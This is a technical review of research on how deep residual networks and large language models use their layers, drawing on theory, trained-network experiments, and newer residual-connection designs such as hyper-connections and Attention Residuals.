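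The factor in front is 1 when N = 1 and σ when N = 2. For very large N it approaches σ², so a weight that starts at 0.01 initially grows 10,000 times more slowly than in the one-layer model. We used their solutions to calculate how long a weight with a target of 1 takes to reach 0.9.

| Starting value of σ | N = 1 | N = 2 | Very large N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 3.1 |
| 0.01 | 2.3 | 6.8 | 106 |
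| 0.0001 | 2.3 | 11.4 | about 10,000 |

Starting from 0.5, an extremely deep model takes only about twice as long to learn as a one-layer model, which fits Saxe and colleagues' finding. From a small start, the delay grows enormously with depth. Residual networks avoid much of this delay for signals that the skip connections already carry, because each block multiplies such a signal by a factor near 1, so the product of these factors does not start near zero. New features that several branches must build together still start slowly.

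A weight with a larger target grows faster, and depth also widens this difference, enough in a deep model that the network learns features almost one at a time. Gissin and colleagues call this incremental learning. For two features with targets of 1.1 and 1, they count learning as incremental if the first reaches 90% of its target before the second reaches 10%. By their bounds, this requires an initialization below about 10⁻¹⁰ in a two-layer model, but just under 0.001 is small enough in a very deep one. In general, the initialization must be exponentially small at depth 2 but only polynomially small from depth 3 onward. They saw incremental learning in experiments with several kinds of model, including matrix products and convolutional linear networks.

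If a few features are enough to fit the training data, the network stops learning new ones. The solution is then sparse (it uses few features) or, for matrices, low in rank (the matrix keeps few independent directions of its input). Extra layers strengthen this bias toward simple functions. But the bias does not favour solutions with few layers, because every path in these models goes through all N layers.

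In *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks*, Yaras, Wang and colleagues (2023) prove that if the target matrix has rank r, gradient descent changes each weight matrix in essentially only 2r of its directions. In their example, three layers with 30 × 30 matrices learn a target of rank 3, so each layer learns in 6 of its 30 directions, but all the layers still take part. Yaras and colleagues use the result to build much smaller networks with the same learning dynamics, which are narrower than the originals but no shallower. They also analyse why each layer of a trained classifier tends to improve the separation between categories by about the same factor, a pattern that uses the whole depth.

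### The cheapest weights

Another approach is to study which solutions weight decay favours, regardless of the path that training takes. Weight decay penalises the sum of the squared weights, so it favours functions that a network can compute with small weights. *On the inductive bias of infinite-depth ResNets and the bottleneck rank* (Boix-Adsera, 2025) calculates this penalty for linear residual networks with an encoder before the blocks and a decoder after them. A parameter λ sets how heavily weights in the blocks are penalised relative to those in the encoder and decoder.

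Take a network that handles a single number and must multiply it by 10, with λ = 1 and two layers of weights in each branch. Boix-Adsera's formula gives these costs:

| Residual blocks in use | Cost |
|---|---|
| 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 3.8 |
| 54 | 3.35 |

The solution with the lowest penalty uses all 54 blocks, each amplifying the signal by about 4%. Most of the reduction in the penalty comes from the first few blocks, so the pressure to use all of them is weak, but there is no pressure to use fewer. If the network only has to multiply by 1 or less, though, the solution with the lowest penalty leaves every block at zero and uses only the encoder and decoder.

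The penalty favours low rank, at least when λ is small. With λ = 0.01, the penalty is about 0.086 for a deep network that stretches one direction by 20, and about 0.158 for one that stretches two directions by 10 each. It nearly doubles even though the total stretch (the sum of the singular values) is the same. As λ approaches zero, the penalty becomes proportional to the rank. When λ is large, the penalty is the total stretch, so it is the same for both networks.

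For networks with ReLU, Boix-Adsera uses the bottleneck rank, an idea from Arthur Jacot's work on networks without skip connections. A function's bottleneck rank is the smallest number k such that the function can compress its input to k numbers and then compute its output from them alone. In the limit of infinite depth and small λ, the cost lies between two measures of rank, the upper of which is the bottleneck rank.

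The proof constructs a network with a small penalty. Its early layers compute the k numbers, its last layers turn them into the output, and the many layers between only amplify them. The early and late layers' share of the penalty becomes negligible. A function that reduces its input to one number after ten dependent steps therefore has about the same penalty as one that does so after a single step. Any function with a single output number has a bottleneck rank of at most 1, since a network can compute the output first and then pass it on, so in this limit the penalty is almost the same for copying one input as for computing the parity of 20 bits.

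At finite depth, the extra steps do require a larger weight norm, and Boix-Adsera notes that the minimum norm only approximates the inductive bias. Training may not find the minimum-norm weights, and without weight decay the bias may be different. The result still rules out a general argument that small weights in a deep residual network imply few sequential steps.

### Very wide networks

A third body of theory concerns networks so wide that each weight barely changes during training. Such a network behaves like kernel regression, which predicts the answer for a new input by comparing it with the training inputs, using a fixed measure of similarity. Here the similarity of two inputs is given by the neural tangent kernel, which is the dot product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at those inputs, averaged over random initialisations.

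*Spectral Analysis of the Neural Tangent Kernel for Deep Residual Networks* (Belfer, Geifman and colleagues, 2021) compares the kernels of fully connected ReLU networks with and without skip connections. It breaks each kernel into patterns of different frequencies, where a high-frequency pattern changes quickly as the input moves. For inputs spread evenly over a sphere in d dimensions, both kernels' weight on frequency k falls as k^(−d). In three dimensions, doubling the frequency makes a pattern about eight times slower to learn. Both kinds of deep network are therefore biased towards smooth functions to a similar degree, and they can learn the same class of functions. They may still learn different functions from the same dataset, because the exact weights differ.

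In one case, theory predicts that a deep network becomes a shallow one. Belfer and colleagues proved that if the last layer stays fixed and the branch scale shrinks faster than 1/√L, where L is the depth, the kernel of an infinitely deep residual network becomes that of a network with one hidden layer. Barzilai, Geifman and colleagues (2022), in *A Kernel Perspective of Skip Connections in Convolutional Networks*, showed that if the last layer also trains, the limit is a linear model with no hidden layers.

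How strongly this supports a shallow bias depends on the learning rate. With a branch scale of 1/L, the total contribution of L branches to the kernel shrinks as 1/L. But Chaintron and colleagues use a learning rate proportional to L, which cancels that factor, so the branches keep learning.

Barzilai and colleagues also connect short paths to the function a convolutional network learns. They prove a lower bound on the weight that the residual kernel gives to each pattern. Up to scale factors, this bound is a sum of the corresponding bounds for plain networks of every depth from 1 to L layers. They present this as a theoretical justification for Veit and colleagues' ensemble view, but the result compares only lower bounds and applies only to very wide networks.

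In the shallower networks in this sum, each output depends on fewer pixels. With filters three pixels wide, an output depends on 3 neighbouring pixels after one layer, 5 after two and 21 after ten. The residual kernel therefore favours functions of nearby pixels more than the plain kernel does. Barzilai and colleagues found the same difference in real 8-layer networks trained on CIFAR-10. Here, short paths make the solution more local but not necessarily shallower, because a function of a few nearby pixels can still take many dependent steps to compute.

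The kernel results are least reliable on the benefits of depth. Belfer and colleagues ran kernel regression on CIFAR-10 with the kernels of networks of different depths. Accuracy with the plain kernel fell from 58.3% at 5 layers to 48.3% at 100, while the residual kernel, with a branch scale of 1/√L, reached 58.3% at both depths. On SVHN, a set of photographs of house numbers, the plain kernel dropped from 74.4% to 21.1% and the residual one stayed at about 78%. In this theory, skip connections stop depth from reducing accuracy, but extra layers bring almost no gain. Real residual networks do gain from extra layers, as Abdi and Nahavandi's comparison showed. Belfer and colleagues suggest that the theory's assumptions may not hold for real networks of finite width, whose weights can move far enough during training to learn new features.

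## When a shallow solution and a deep one both fit, which does training find?

Theory alone does not settle which solution training favours, so the question needs experiments on trained networks. An experiment can show that training favours one solution only if the same network could have learned either. If the network has too few layers for the deep solution, the result shows only that gradient descent can find the shallow one.

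### Do extra layers delay the answer?

Galanti and Galanti (2022), in *On the Implicit Bias Towards Depth Minimization in Deep Neural Networks*, trained image classifiers of increasing depth and looked for the first layer at which the categories are easy to tell apart. They built on neural collapse, a pattern Papyan, Han and Donoho reported in 2020, in which the activations just before the final layer gather into tight clusters late in training, one for each category.

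For each hidden layer i, Galanti and Galanti average the activations of all the training images in a category. They then assign every image to the category with the nearest average:

ĥᵢ(x) = the category c with the smallest ‖fᵢ(x) − μᵢ(c)‖,

where fᵢ(x) is the activation vector of image x at layer i and μᵢ(c) is the average for category c. A layer is nearest-class-centre separable if this rule classifies every training image correctly. Their "effective depth" is the first such layer. A revised version of the paper from later in 2022, with Ido Ben-Shaul as third author, allows a fraction ε of errors and calls the result the ε-effective depth. Both are readout depths, measured with a classifier that has no trainable weights of its own.

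Separable categories need not form tight clusters. Galanti and Galanti measure tightness with

V = (Var₁ + Var₂) / (2‖μ₁ − μ₂‖²),

the spread of two categories relative to the distance between their centres. If one category lies on a circle of radius 1 around the point (−1, 0) and another on the same circle around (1, 0), the nearest centre is always the right one, but V is 0.25. Full collapse means that V approaches zero.

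Under the minimal depth hypothesis, each dataset has some depth L₀ beyond which extra layers do not raise a network's effective depth. If L₀ is at most 8, a 16-layer network would separate the categories at about the same layer as an 8-layer one, instead of using all 16 layers to do so.

The results on CIFAR-10 agree with the hypothesis. In fully connected networks with 8 and 16 hidden layers, every layer from the fifth onward showed collapse, and Galanti and Galanti put the effective depth at 4. This was also the smallest depth at which a network could fit more than 99% of the training images. For convolutional networks the corresponding depth was 5. In the revised version, convolutional networks with 8 or more hidden layers separated the categories by about layer 8. The layer differs between the versions, but in both it stops moving later as the networks get deeper.

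These experiments test a preference because a 16-layer network could in principle separate the categories at any layer from about the fifth to the last. An early readout also limits composition depth in a way that a late one does not, since if layer 5 separates the training images, classifying them needed at most five layers in sequence.

### Random labels

Effective depth rises when the labels are harder to fit. Galanti and Galanti trained fully connected 10-layer networks on CIFAR-10 after replacing 0%, 25%, 50% or 75% of the labels with random ones. At the fourth layer, V was about 0.28 with clean labels, about 0.6 with 25% random labels and above 1 with 50% or 75%. The nearest-centre rule was fully accurate at that layer with clean labels but not with random ones, although the whole network still fitted the training set in both cases.

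The revised version reports a sharper change on MNIST. With ε = 0.01, the effective depth of a 10-layer network was 5 with clean labels and 10 with 2% of the labels corrupted. Part of this jump comes from the threshold. A layer that classified every digit correctly would disagree with 2% of the labels and so fail a test that allows 1% error. The network may still have recognised the digits by layer 5 and used the remaining layers to memorise the exceptions.

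*Comparative Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (Galanti, Galanti and Ben-Shaul, 2023), the published version, uses effective depth to predict test error. Suppose a network trained on one set of images has an effective depth of 5, but fitting those images plus a second set with 10% wrong labels needs a depth of 7. The network is then unlikely to misclassify much more than 10% of the second set. If it did, its answers would be a labelling with more errors that a depth of 5 can fit, although the labelling with 10% errors needs a depth of 7. The argument assumes that the network's mistakes fall at random and that labellings with more errors need at least as much depth.

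Nobody can compute the smallest sufficient depth directly, so the estimate comes from training five networks of a given depth and keeping the best. "Minimal" here means the shallowest solution that gradient descent found, which Galanti and Galanti acknowledge is not necessarily the shallowest possible. The published abstract claims only that networks "tend to have small effective depths".

### Why short residual paths cannot be the cause

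The main networks in these experiments are plain stacks of layers with no skip connections. Each has only one path from input to output, so short residual paths cannot explain why it separates the categories early, and some other part of training must be enough to cause this.

The first version also includes one residual network, ResNet-18, trained on several image datasets. Galanti and Galanti measured collapse after each group of residual blocks and found it at the last few points. On one dataset, the collapsed layers already matched the full network's accuracy. But the network's depth was fixed, so the experiment does not test the minimal depth hypothesis for residual networks or show whether skip connections strengthen the effect.

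Weight decay is another possible cause, since every network was trained with a penalty of 0.0005 on its squared weights. Without a comparison at zero weight decay, we cannot separate the effect of gradient descent from that of the penalty.

A simpler possibility is that nothing in training delays the separation. Every layer can help by pushing the categories further apart, and there is no advantage in leaving this to later layers. The layers after the fifth also contribute, since collapse generally became stronger with depth. This fits the pattern that Yaras and colleagues analyse, in which each layer improves the separation by about the same factor. If that factor does not depend on the number of layers, the separation passes any fixed threshold at the same layer in a deep network as in a shallower one, while later layers keep tightening the clusters. A network can therefore have a constant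 effective depth and still use all its layers.

### Shortcuts to step-by-step procedures

Image classification has no known step-by-step solution to compare with the shallow one, but simulating a finite automaton does. A finite automaton has a fixed set of states and a rule that gives the next state from the current state and the next input. A light switch, for example, has two states and two inputs, "toggle" and "do nothing". The obvious way to find the state after 100 inputs is to apply the rule 100 times, which has a composition depth of 100.

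*Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) defines a shortcut as a network that computes the same states as an automaton, but whose number of layers grows more slowly than the number of inputs, T. Liu and colleagues look for shortcuts of moderate width, because a very wide network could memorise the answer to every possible sequence in a constant number of layers.

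They prove that a shortcut with about log T layers always exists. Each input is a function from states to states, and composing functions is associative, so the network can combine them in any grouping. It combines neighbouring inputs into pairs, then the pairs into groups of four, and so on, so 100 inputs take seven rounds instead of 100 steps.

Many automata have even shallower shortcuts. For the light switch, one transformer layer is enough. Attention counts the toggles in the whole sequence at once, and the feed-forward network checks whether the count is odd. Liu and colleagues prove that a constant number of layers can handle a large class of automata, called solvable. The rearrangements of five objects are outside this class, and a constant number of layers cannot handle them unless a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is false.

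To find out whether training reaches these solutions, Liu and colleagues trained small transformers with 1 to 16 layers on 19 automata, using random sequences of 100 inputs. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on new sequences of the same kind. More complex automata needed more layers. Training was unstable. Results differed widely between runs, and accuracy sometimes fell as training continued.

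The shortcuts often failed outside the training distribution. Accuracy on the light-switch task fell when Liu and colleagues changed the proportion of toggles, and it fell sharply on sequences longer than those in training. An LSTM, a recurrent network that updates its state one input at a time, stayed perfectly accurate in both tests. The transformers had apparently learned to count toggles and map each count to odd or even. A sequence of 100 fair coin flips has 80 or more heads less than once in a billion tries, so counts that high would almost never have appeared in training.

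These results show what transformers can learn, but not which solution training favours when both are available. The transformers had at most 16 layers, so they could not compute 100 steps one layer at a time in a single pass. When Liu and colleagues trained transformers to write down intermediate states, with attention biased toward recent positions, the models learned the step-by-step method and generalised to longer sequences. Writing down each state lets a shallow network take as many steps as it needs, so the training format largely determined which solution the models learned.

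### When the step-by-step method is available

Li, Guo and Andreas (2025), in *(How) Do Language Models Track State?*, come closer to a test of preference. They trained and fine-tuned language models of several sizes and architectures to track a set of objects through a series of rearrangements, and then examined which method each model had learned. They compared four candidates:

- a sequential method, which applies one more rearrangement at each layer
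- a parallel method, which needs a constant number of layers and is possible for three objects
- an associative method, which combines neighbouring rearrangements into larger and larger groups
- a parity-associative method, which first works out whether the total number of swaps is odd or even, and then uses grouping to find the rest of the answer

The two methods should leave different information in the middle layers. In a sequence of 16 rearrangements, a simple classifier reading layer 3 should find the correct arrangement at about 3 of the 16 positions if the model uses the sequential method, and at 8 if it uses the associative one. Li and colleagues also copied activations from one run of a model into another to see which ones changed the answer.

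The models consistently learned the associative or the parity-associative method. Li and colleagues found no evidence of the sequential method, even in models with enough layers to implement it. This is better evidence of a preference than the automata experiments provide, because these models could have implemented the deep solution. Training also required the arrangement after every step, so the intermediate results that the sequential method needs were themselves correct outputs. In the s + ab model, deep routes lose because their intermediate results are useless at first, but that explanation does not account for this result.

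Li and colleagues also found no evidence that the models learned the shallowest method, which is fully parallel, even where it was theoretically possible. The models instead learned methods whose composition depth grows with the logarithm of the sequence length, between the two extremes. If training favoured the fewest possible steps, the models should have learned the parallel method for three objects, though a method that exists in theory may be hard for gradient descent to find.

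Which of the two methods a model learned varied randomly between training runs. The difference in method sometimes had a large effect on accuracy on long sequences, because the models had trouble implementing the grouping step of the parity-associative method reliably. Li and colleagues could steer models toward one method by first training them on a task that encouraged or discouraged the parity heuristic. The preference therefore depends on what the network has already learned and on the number of steps.

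### Memorising answers or combining facts

A network can answer a two-step question, such as where a book's author was born, by memorising the answer (composition depth one) or by combining two facts (depth two). The training data contain the single facts and some of the two-step questions, and both solutions fit those questions.

*How do Transformers Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (2025) and *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) trained small transformers from scratch on artificial facts and tested them on four kinds of new two-step question. Some facts appeared in training both alone and inside two-step questions, while others appeared only alone. Both papers found the same order of events.

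| First fact in training | Second fact in training | Accuracy on new two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Alone and in two-step questions | Alone and in two-step questions | Poor at first, then rises long after the network fits the training set, eventually to 100% |
| Only alone | Alone and in two-step questions | Improves later still, and only partly |
| Alone and in two-step questions | Only alone | Stays near chance |
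| Only alone | Only alone | Stays near chance |

The network memorises first, which fits the training questions quickly but doesn't help with new ones, and starts to combine facts much later. The shallow route also learns first in the s + ab model, but there the deep route stops learning once the shallow one has removed the error. These transformers, however, went on to learn the composed rule after they had fitted the training questions almost perfectly.

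One difference is that the s + ab model covers only one question, while a stored fact can help answer many. With 1,000 people and 10 relations, there are 10,000 single facts and 100,000 two-step questions. A network that stores every fact twice can answer all the two-step questions with 20,000 entries, instead of the 100,000 needed to store each answer separately. Weight decay, which many researchers use to explain such delayed generalisation, could favour the deeper solution because it takes less weight to store.

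The failures in the last two rows of the table probably come from how transformers store facts. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* (2026) describes earlier work by Wang and others (2024), who found that the lower layers identify the intermediate entity (here the author) and the upper layers use it to retrieve the answer. The layers do not share weights, so the upper layers need their own copy of each second fact. If a fact appears in training only on its own, the model can recall it without that copy, so training does not push the model to create one.

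The network's capacity also affects the outcome. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* (2025) reports on small models trained to prioritise two-step answers over single facts. These models memorised the two-step answers, barely learned the single facts and failed on every held-out question. The proposed explanation is that memorising filled the models' capacity, so learning the facts needed for the composed rule would have meant forgetting memorised answers, which would have raised the loss. The shortage of capacity seems to have trapped the models in the memorised solution rather than pushing them toward the more compact rule.

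The initial weights also matter. *Are Transformers Able to Reason by Connecting Separated Knowledge in Training Data?* (2025) cites work in which their scale pushed training toward a composed solution on the same task. Changing the training objective can have a similar effect. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers* describes a method that also trains the model to map each intermediate entity to itself, so that the first step's output has the form the second step expects. Models trained this way answered two-step questions without ever seeing one in training. The usual failure therefore comes at least partly from which solution training finds, since changing the objective was enough to produce the composed rule.

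### Preference and ability

The table compares the solutions open to each network with the one that training found.

| Experiment | Solutions open to the network | What training found | Outside the training data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Galanti and Galanti, plain image classifiers | Separate the categories early or late | Early, at a layer that stops rising with depth | Ordinary test images only |
| Liu and colleagues, automata with 100 inputs | Shortcuts only, unless the model writes down its steps | Shortcuts | Often failed |
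| Li and colleagues, rearrangements | Sequential, associative and sometimes parallel | Associative, with or without a parity heuristic | Depended on the method |
| Two-step composition, small transformers | Memorise or combine | Memorising first, combining much later | Memorised answers failed, and the composed rule worked for some facts |

The clearest evidence of a preference comes from experiments on two-step composition, in which training finds the shallow solution first. It later finds the deeper one if that solution works for many questions, the network has enough capacity and training continues long enough. Researchers who stopped training early would see a strong shallow bias in a network that would have learned to combine facts with more training.

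Li and colleagues' result suggests a more lasting preference against long chains of steps. But in their task the associative method gives the right answer for every sequence, so a network that learns it loses no accuracy by avoiding the longer chain. The experiment does not show what training would do if a long chain were the only method that worked and the network had enough layers for it.

None of these experiments isolates the effect of short gradient paths. Both the transformers, which all have skip connections, and the plain image classifiers, which have none, often found shallow solutions. A direct test would train networks that differ only in branch scale on a task that has both a shallow and a deep solution, and measure how long each network takes to find the deep one.

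## Do large language models use only some of their layers?

Small transformers often learn shallow solutions first and sometimes keep them. Large language models have far more layers and training data, but many researchers have reported that a good share of their layers seem to do little.

The first reports came from pruning, which removes layers from a trained model so that it takes less computation to run. *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth* (Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein, 2026) describes two such studies from 2024. Men and others scored each layer by how much it changes the running sum. Gromov and others removed up to half the layers with only a small loss in next-word prediction. Like the deletion experiments on image networks, pruning shows that a model can work without certain layers, but it doesn't show what those layers did.

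In *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025) studied what the layers do in the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 3 families of models. Most of their experiments use Llama 3.1 70B, which has 70 billion parameters and 80 layers, and ten questions from GSM8K, a collection of school-level maths problems.

### How much each layer adds

Each layer of these models has two residual branches, attention followed by a feed-forward network. The sum of their outputs is the layer's contribution to the running sum. Csordás and colleagues divided the length of this contribution by the length of the running sum entering the layer.

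In Llama 3.1 70B the ratio was fairly steady through the first half of the network and dropped sharply near the middle, especially for attention. It rose again only in the last few layers.

They also measured the cosine similarity between each contribution and the running sum. A value near zero suggests that the layer writes something new, a negative value suggests that it cancels part of the sum, and a positive value suggests that it strengthens the sum. The similarity was near zero in the very first layers, mostly positive in the next ones, and largely negative in the rest of the first half. It turned positive around the middle, at about the point where the contributions became small.

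These are rough indicators. Csordás and colleagues point out that a layer which cancels one feature and writes another shows up only as cancelling. A small contribution can also matter a lot if it lies in a direction that the output layer is sensitive to.

### Skipping a layer

To test directly how much a layer matters, Csordás and colleagues ran each prompt twice, skipping one layer the second time, and measured how much each later layer's contribution changed relative to its original size. They kept the largest change over all words and prompts, because a late layer might matter only rarely.

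Skipping a layer changed what the later layers computed a lot if it was in the first half of the network, but only a little if it was in the second half. Skipping a late layer still changed the output probabilities about as much as skipping an early one. The late layers therefore matter for the answer but hardly depend on each other, much like the layers in the network of votes described earlier.

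In a further test, Csordás and colleagues skipped the layer only for the words up to some point in the text and measured the effect on the words after it. Layers in the second half had almost no effect on those later words, apart from a few near the very top. Part of this is unavoidable, because the output of layer 70 of 80 at one word can reach later words only through attention in layers 71 to 80, and the last layer's output can't reach them at all. But this would produce a gradual decline towards the top, so it doesn't explain the drop in the middle.

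The logit lens gives similar results. It applies the model's output layer to the running sum after each layer, as if the network ended there. In Llama 3.1 70B, these early predictions began to move quickly towards the final one around the middle layer. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the first half of the network gathers and combines information, while the second half adjusts the probabilities for the next word.

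Qwen 3 32B, which has 64 layers, does not follow this pattern. Its early layers seemed to work independently of each other. Around layer 40 the model began to combine information from earlier words, and at that point all the preceding layers mattered. The late layers still had little effect on future words. So training a residual network often, but not always, produces a first half that builds and a second half that refines.

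### Do harder problems use more layers?

If a model solves a problem in steps, the later steps need the results of the earlier ones, so they should happen in later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested for this by replacing the running sum at one word and one layer with an average over other examples. If the answer changes, the model still needed information from that word at that layer.

In an arithmetic problem, all the words mattered until about the middle of the network, and the numbers for later operations were not needed in later layers than those for earlier ones. The results for two-step factual questions were less clear, but the second half of the network again seemed to do little useful computation.

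For a more systematic test, they calculated a depth score, the average layer number weighted by how much each layer affects later words. If only layers 10 and 30 mattered, and mattered equally, the score would be 20. They calculated it on MATH, which contains competition problems graded by difficulty, and MQuAKE, which contains questions that require a known number of factual steps. With 20 examples at each level, the score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps.

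This test could miss a real increase. The small transformers that Li, Guo and Andreas trained to track rearrangements combined steps in groups, so doubling the number of steps added only one round of computation. A shift of one or two layers in an 80-layer model would be hard to see in 20 examples. If the answer spells out its intermediate steps, each word may also need only shallow computation, however hard the whole problem is.

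Csordás and colleagues also trained small models from scratch on arithmetic, and these did use more layers for later steps. The effect was stronger when the models were trained to predict only the answers, not the mostly unpredictable questions. It was strongest in MoEUT, a transformer that reuses the same layers several times. On problems longer than those in training, training the models to predict only the answers raised MoEUT's accuracy from 36% to 63% and an ordinary transformer's from 41% to 48%.

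Gradient descent can therefore find solutions whose depth grows with the problem. However, when Csordás and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B on similar arithmetic, the changes were mostly confined to the last word or two before the answer. The comparison rests on a few examples they inspected by hand, but it suggests that the training data and what the model has already learned affect how much depth it uses.

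### Do deeper models compute something new?

A deeper model might do the same computation as a shallower one and then do more, or it might spread the same computation over more layers. To test which happens, Csordás and colleagues compared two independently trained models, Qwen 2.5 1.5B with 28 layers and Qwen 2.5 14B with 48. For every pair of layers, one from each model, they trained a linear map to predict the larger model's running sum from the smaller one's.

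Each layer of the larger model matched best with the layer at the same relative depth in the smaller one, so layer 24 of 48 corresponded to about layer 14 of 28. If the larger model did extra work at the end, its last layers should instead have been hard to predict from the smaller model. Csordás and colleagues conclude that the larger model is a stretched version of the smaller one.

This evidence comes from a single pair of models. Any two language models will match in their first and last layers, because both start from the same words and finish by predicting the next one. The match in the middle layers is more informative, though a linear map can predict most of the running sum and still miss a small part that contains new information.

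Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, extended the comparison to more sizes of Qwen 2.5. They define effective depth in three ways:

- the layer at which the contributions turn from cancelling the running sum to strengthening it
- the layer at which the logit lens prediction gets within half of its maximum distance from the final one (measured by KL divergence, which compares two probability distributions)
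- the first layer at which the top five words of the logit lens overlap with the final top five by more than 0.3

The last two are forms of readout depth. The table gives GSM8K results for the base models, with layers numbered from 0 and percentages relative to the total number of layers.

| Model | Layers | Contributions turn positive | Distance to final prediction halves | Top five words overlap |
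|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 28 | 16 (61%) | 22 (82%) | 23 (86%) |
| 7B | 28 | 11 (43%) | 23 (86%) | 24 (89%) |
| 14B | 48 | 30 (65%) | 40 (85%) | 45 (96%) |
| 32B | 64 | 46 (73%) | 57 (91%) | 59 (94%) |

Hu and colleagues conclude that the number of effective layers grows with model size while the proportion stays about the same. If anything, the proportion drifts upwards in the larger models. The three definitions also disagree widely. For the 32B model, one places the change at layer 46 and another at layer 59. By the readout measures, even the last tenth of the network changes the prediction considerably, so it is hard to call those layers unused.

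The result differs from what Galanti and Galanti found in image classifiers, where the layer that first separated the categories stopped moving later once networks were deep enough. In these language models, the transition moves later with every increase in depth. Many small steps spread over whatever depth is available would produce this pattern, but a fixed shallow solution followed by idle layers would not.

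The type of training made little difference to effective depth. DeepSeek-R1-Distill models, which learned to write long chains of reasoning, had about the same effective depth as the models they came from. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, the 14B base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions all reached the first transition at layer 30.

Task difficulty also mattered little. The 14B base model reached the same transition at layer 27 on HellaSwag, a test of everyday language understanding, and at layer 30 on both GSM8K and AIME24. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their logit lens measures are unstable. For one reasoning model, the KL measure gave layer 1 on GSM8K but layers 20 and 24 on the other two tasks.

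### The curse of depth

*The Curse of Depth in Large Language Models* (Sun, Song and colleagues, 2025) reported that deep layers are less effective than expected in the Llama, Mistral, DeepSeek and Qwen families. It attributes this to pre-layer normalisation, in which each branch rescales its input to a standard size before using it. Most current language models use this design because it makes training stable.

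This weakens late branches in the same way as batch normalisation does in image networks, because the running sum keeps growing while each branch's output stays about the same size. *Learning in Compact Spaces with Approximately Normalized Transformer* (2025) estimates that, if the layers' outputs are unrelated, the running sum after L layers is about √L times as long as one layer's output. After 80 layers, the next layer would therefore have to write a vector about nine times as long as usual to overwrite the sum.

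Training could compensate by giving late layers larger weights, but Csordás and colleagues note that most models are trained with weight decay, which discourages this. *Mix-LN* (Li, 2024) had already reported that pre-layer normalisation leads to small gradients in deep layers. Li describes the weakness of these layers as a failure of training, whereas others had treated it as an opportunity to prune them.

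This account explains a gradual decline better than a sudden one. If the relative contribution of layer ℓ falls as 1/√ℓ, it drops by 29% between layers 20 and 40 and by another 29% between layers 40 and 80. In Llama 3.1 70B, however, the contributions held steady and then fell sharply near the middle. Something the model learned must explain the rest.

Sun and colleagues propose a fix, LayerNorm Scaling, which divides the normalised input of layer ℓ by √ℓ. The running sum then grows much more slowly, and they report that deeper layers contribute more as a result. But the scaling also shrinks the late branches' outputs. If each branch's output is proportional to its input and the starting vector has variance 1, branch 32 supplies about 3% of the variance of its layer's output without the scaling and about 0.6% with it.

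That arithmetic describes only an untrained network, but other groups' measurements of trained networks are consistent with it. *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?* (2025) found that skipping late layers affected later computation less with LayerNorm Scaling than without it, and concludes that the method concentrates computation in earlier layers. Late layers contributed more in models that started with fewer layers and gained more during training. *LayerRoPE* (2026), which proposes its own design, reports that models with LayerNorm Scaling got worse beyond 96 layers, while those with ordinary pre-layer normalisation improved up to 256.

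### Changing the residual connection

Two newer designs change how the network combines the outputs of its layers. Hyper-connections keep several running sums side by side, and each layer learns how to mix them, read from them and write to them. *Attention Residuals* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the fixed sum, so that each layer takes a weighted average of the outputs of all the earlier layers, with weights that depend on the word the model is processing.

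Wang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *DepthBench*, compared ten designs under the same conditions. They held the total size at about 400 million parameters, varied the shape from 16 wide layers to 70 narrow ones, and tuned the learning rate for each design. They also repeated the skipping test and swapped pairs of layers. For pairs in the last three quarters of 32-layer models, the table gives the share of pairs in which skipping the earlier layer changes the later one's contribution by more than 45%, and the share in which swapping the two changes the loss by more than 15%.

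| Design | Loss with 16 layers | Loss with 32 layers | Later layer depends on earlier one | Order matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary running sum | 2.759 | 2.782 | 1% | 8% |
| Hyper-connections | 2.729 | 2.699 | 7% | 35% |
| Attention Residuals | 2.751 | 2.718 | 16% | 46% |

Trading width for depth made the model worse with the ordinary running sum but better with either new design, and the improvement continued up to 70 layers. The late layers also depended more on each other in the new designs. Designs that changed only the normalisation, including LayerNorm Scaling, did not benefit consistently from depth.

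This is the best evidence so far that gradient descent does not inevitably produce weak late layers. The optimiser and the data were the same throughout, and changing the residual connection was enough to make the trained models use more of their depth. It doesn't follow that the new designs work by weakening short gradient paths. Chen and colleagues report that Attention Residuals spread the gradient more evenly across layers, but that doesn't show how much of it arrives along paths of each length.

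The comparison also shows that deleting a single layer gives only weak evidence about whether a model benefits from depth. When Wang and colleagues removed one layer at a time, the results were much the same for models with hyper-connections and ordinary models. Losing the first layer was very harmful, while losing most later layers did only modest damage. Yet only the models with hyper-connections gained from extra depth.

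The lower-memory versions of Attention Residuals that developers use in large models gain less from depth. The full version needs access to every earlier output, which takes a lot of memory. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) estimates that a naive implementation stores three times as many activations during training. Chen and colleagues therefore also proposed a block version, which keeps ordinary sums within groups of layers and takes weighted averages over the groups. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the block version did best with 20 layers, at a loss of 2.715, and its loss rose to 2.730 with 32 layers.

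They traced part of the problem to the first group. Until the network has stored one group's output, each layer gives almost no weight to the layers just before it and draws on the input words instead. In the 32-layer model this affected the first eight layers, so stacking gave no benefit in a quarter of the network. The constrained version of hyper-connections, which is more stable in large models, had a different weakness. Its parallel running sums became nearly identical, and it did best with 24 layers.

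The block version at 20 layers still slightly beat the full version at 32, so the advantage of these designs doesn't come only from using more layers. At a fixed model size, going from the widest shape to the deepest raised the computation needed to process a prompt from about 3.0 to 4.4 trillion operations and more than doubled the memory that stores attention data.

There is less evidence from larger models. Attention Residuals still benefited from depth at 1.6 billion parameters. Hyper-connections showed no clear trend at that size, and one of their training runs at 500 million parameters failed when the gradients exploded. Chen and colleagues trained a model with 48 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active for any one word, and report better results on every task they evaluated. In an explainer also titled *Attention Residuals*, Raschka describes the gains as consistent but modest,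 with training costing about 4% more.

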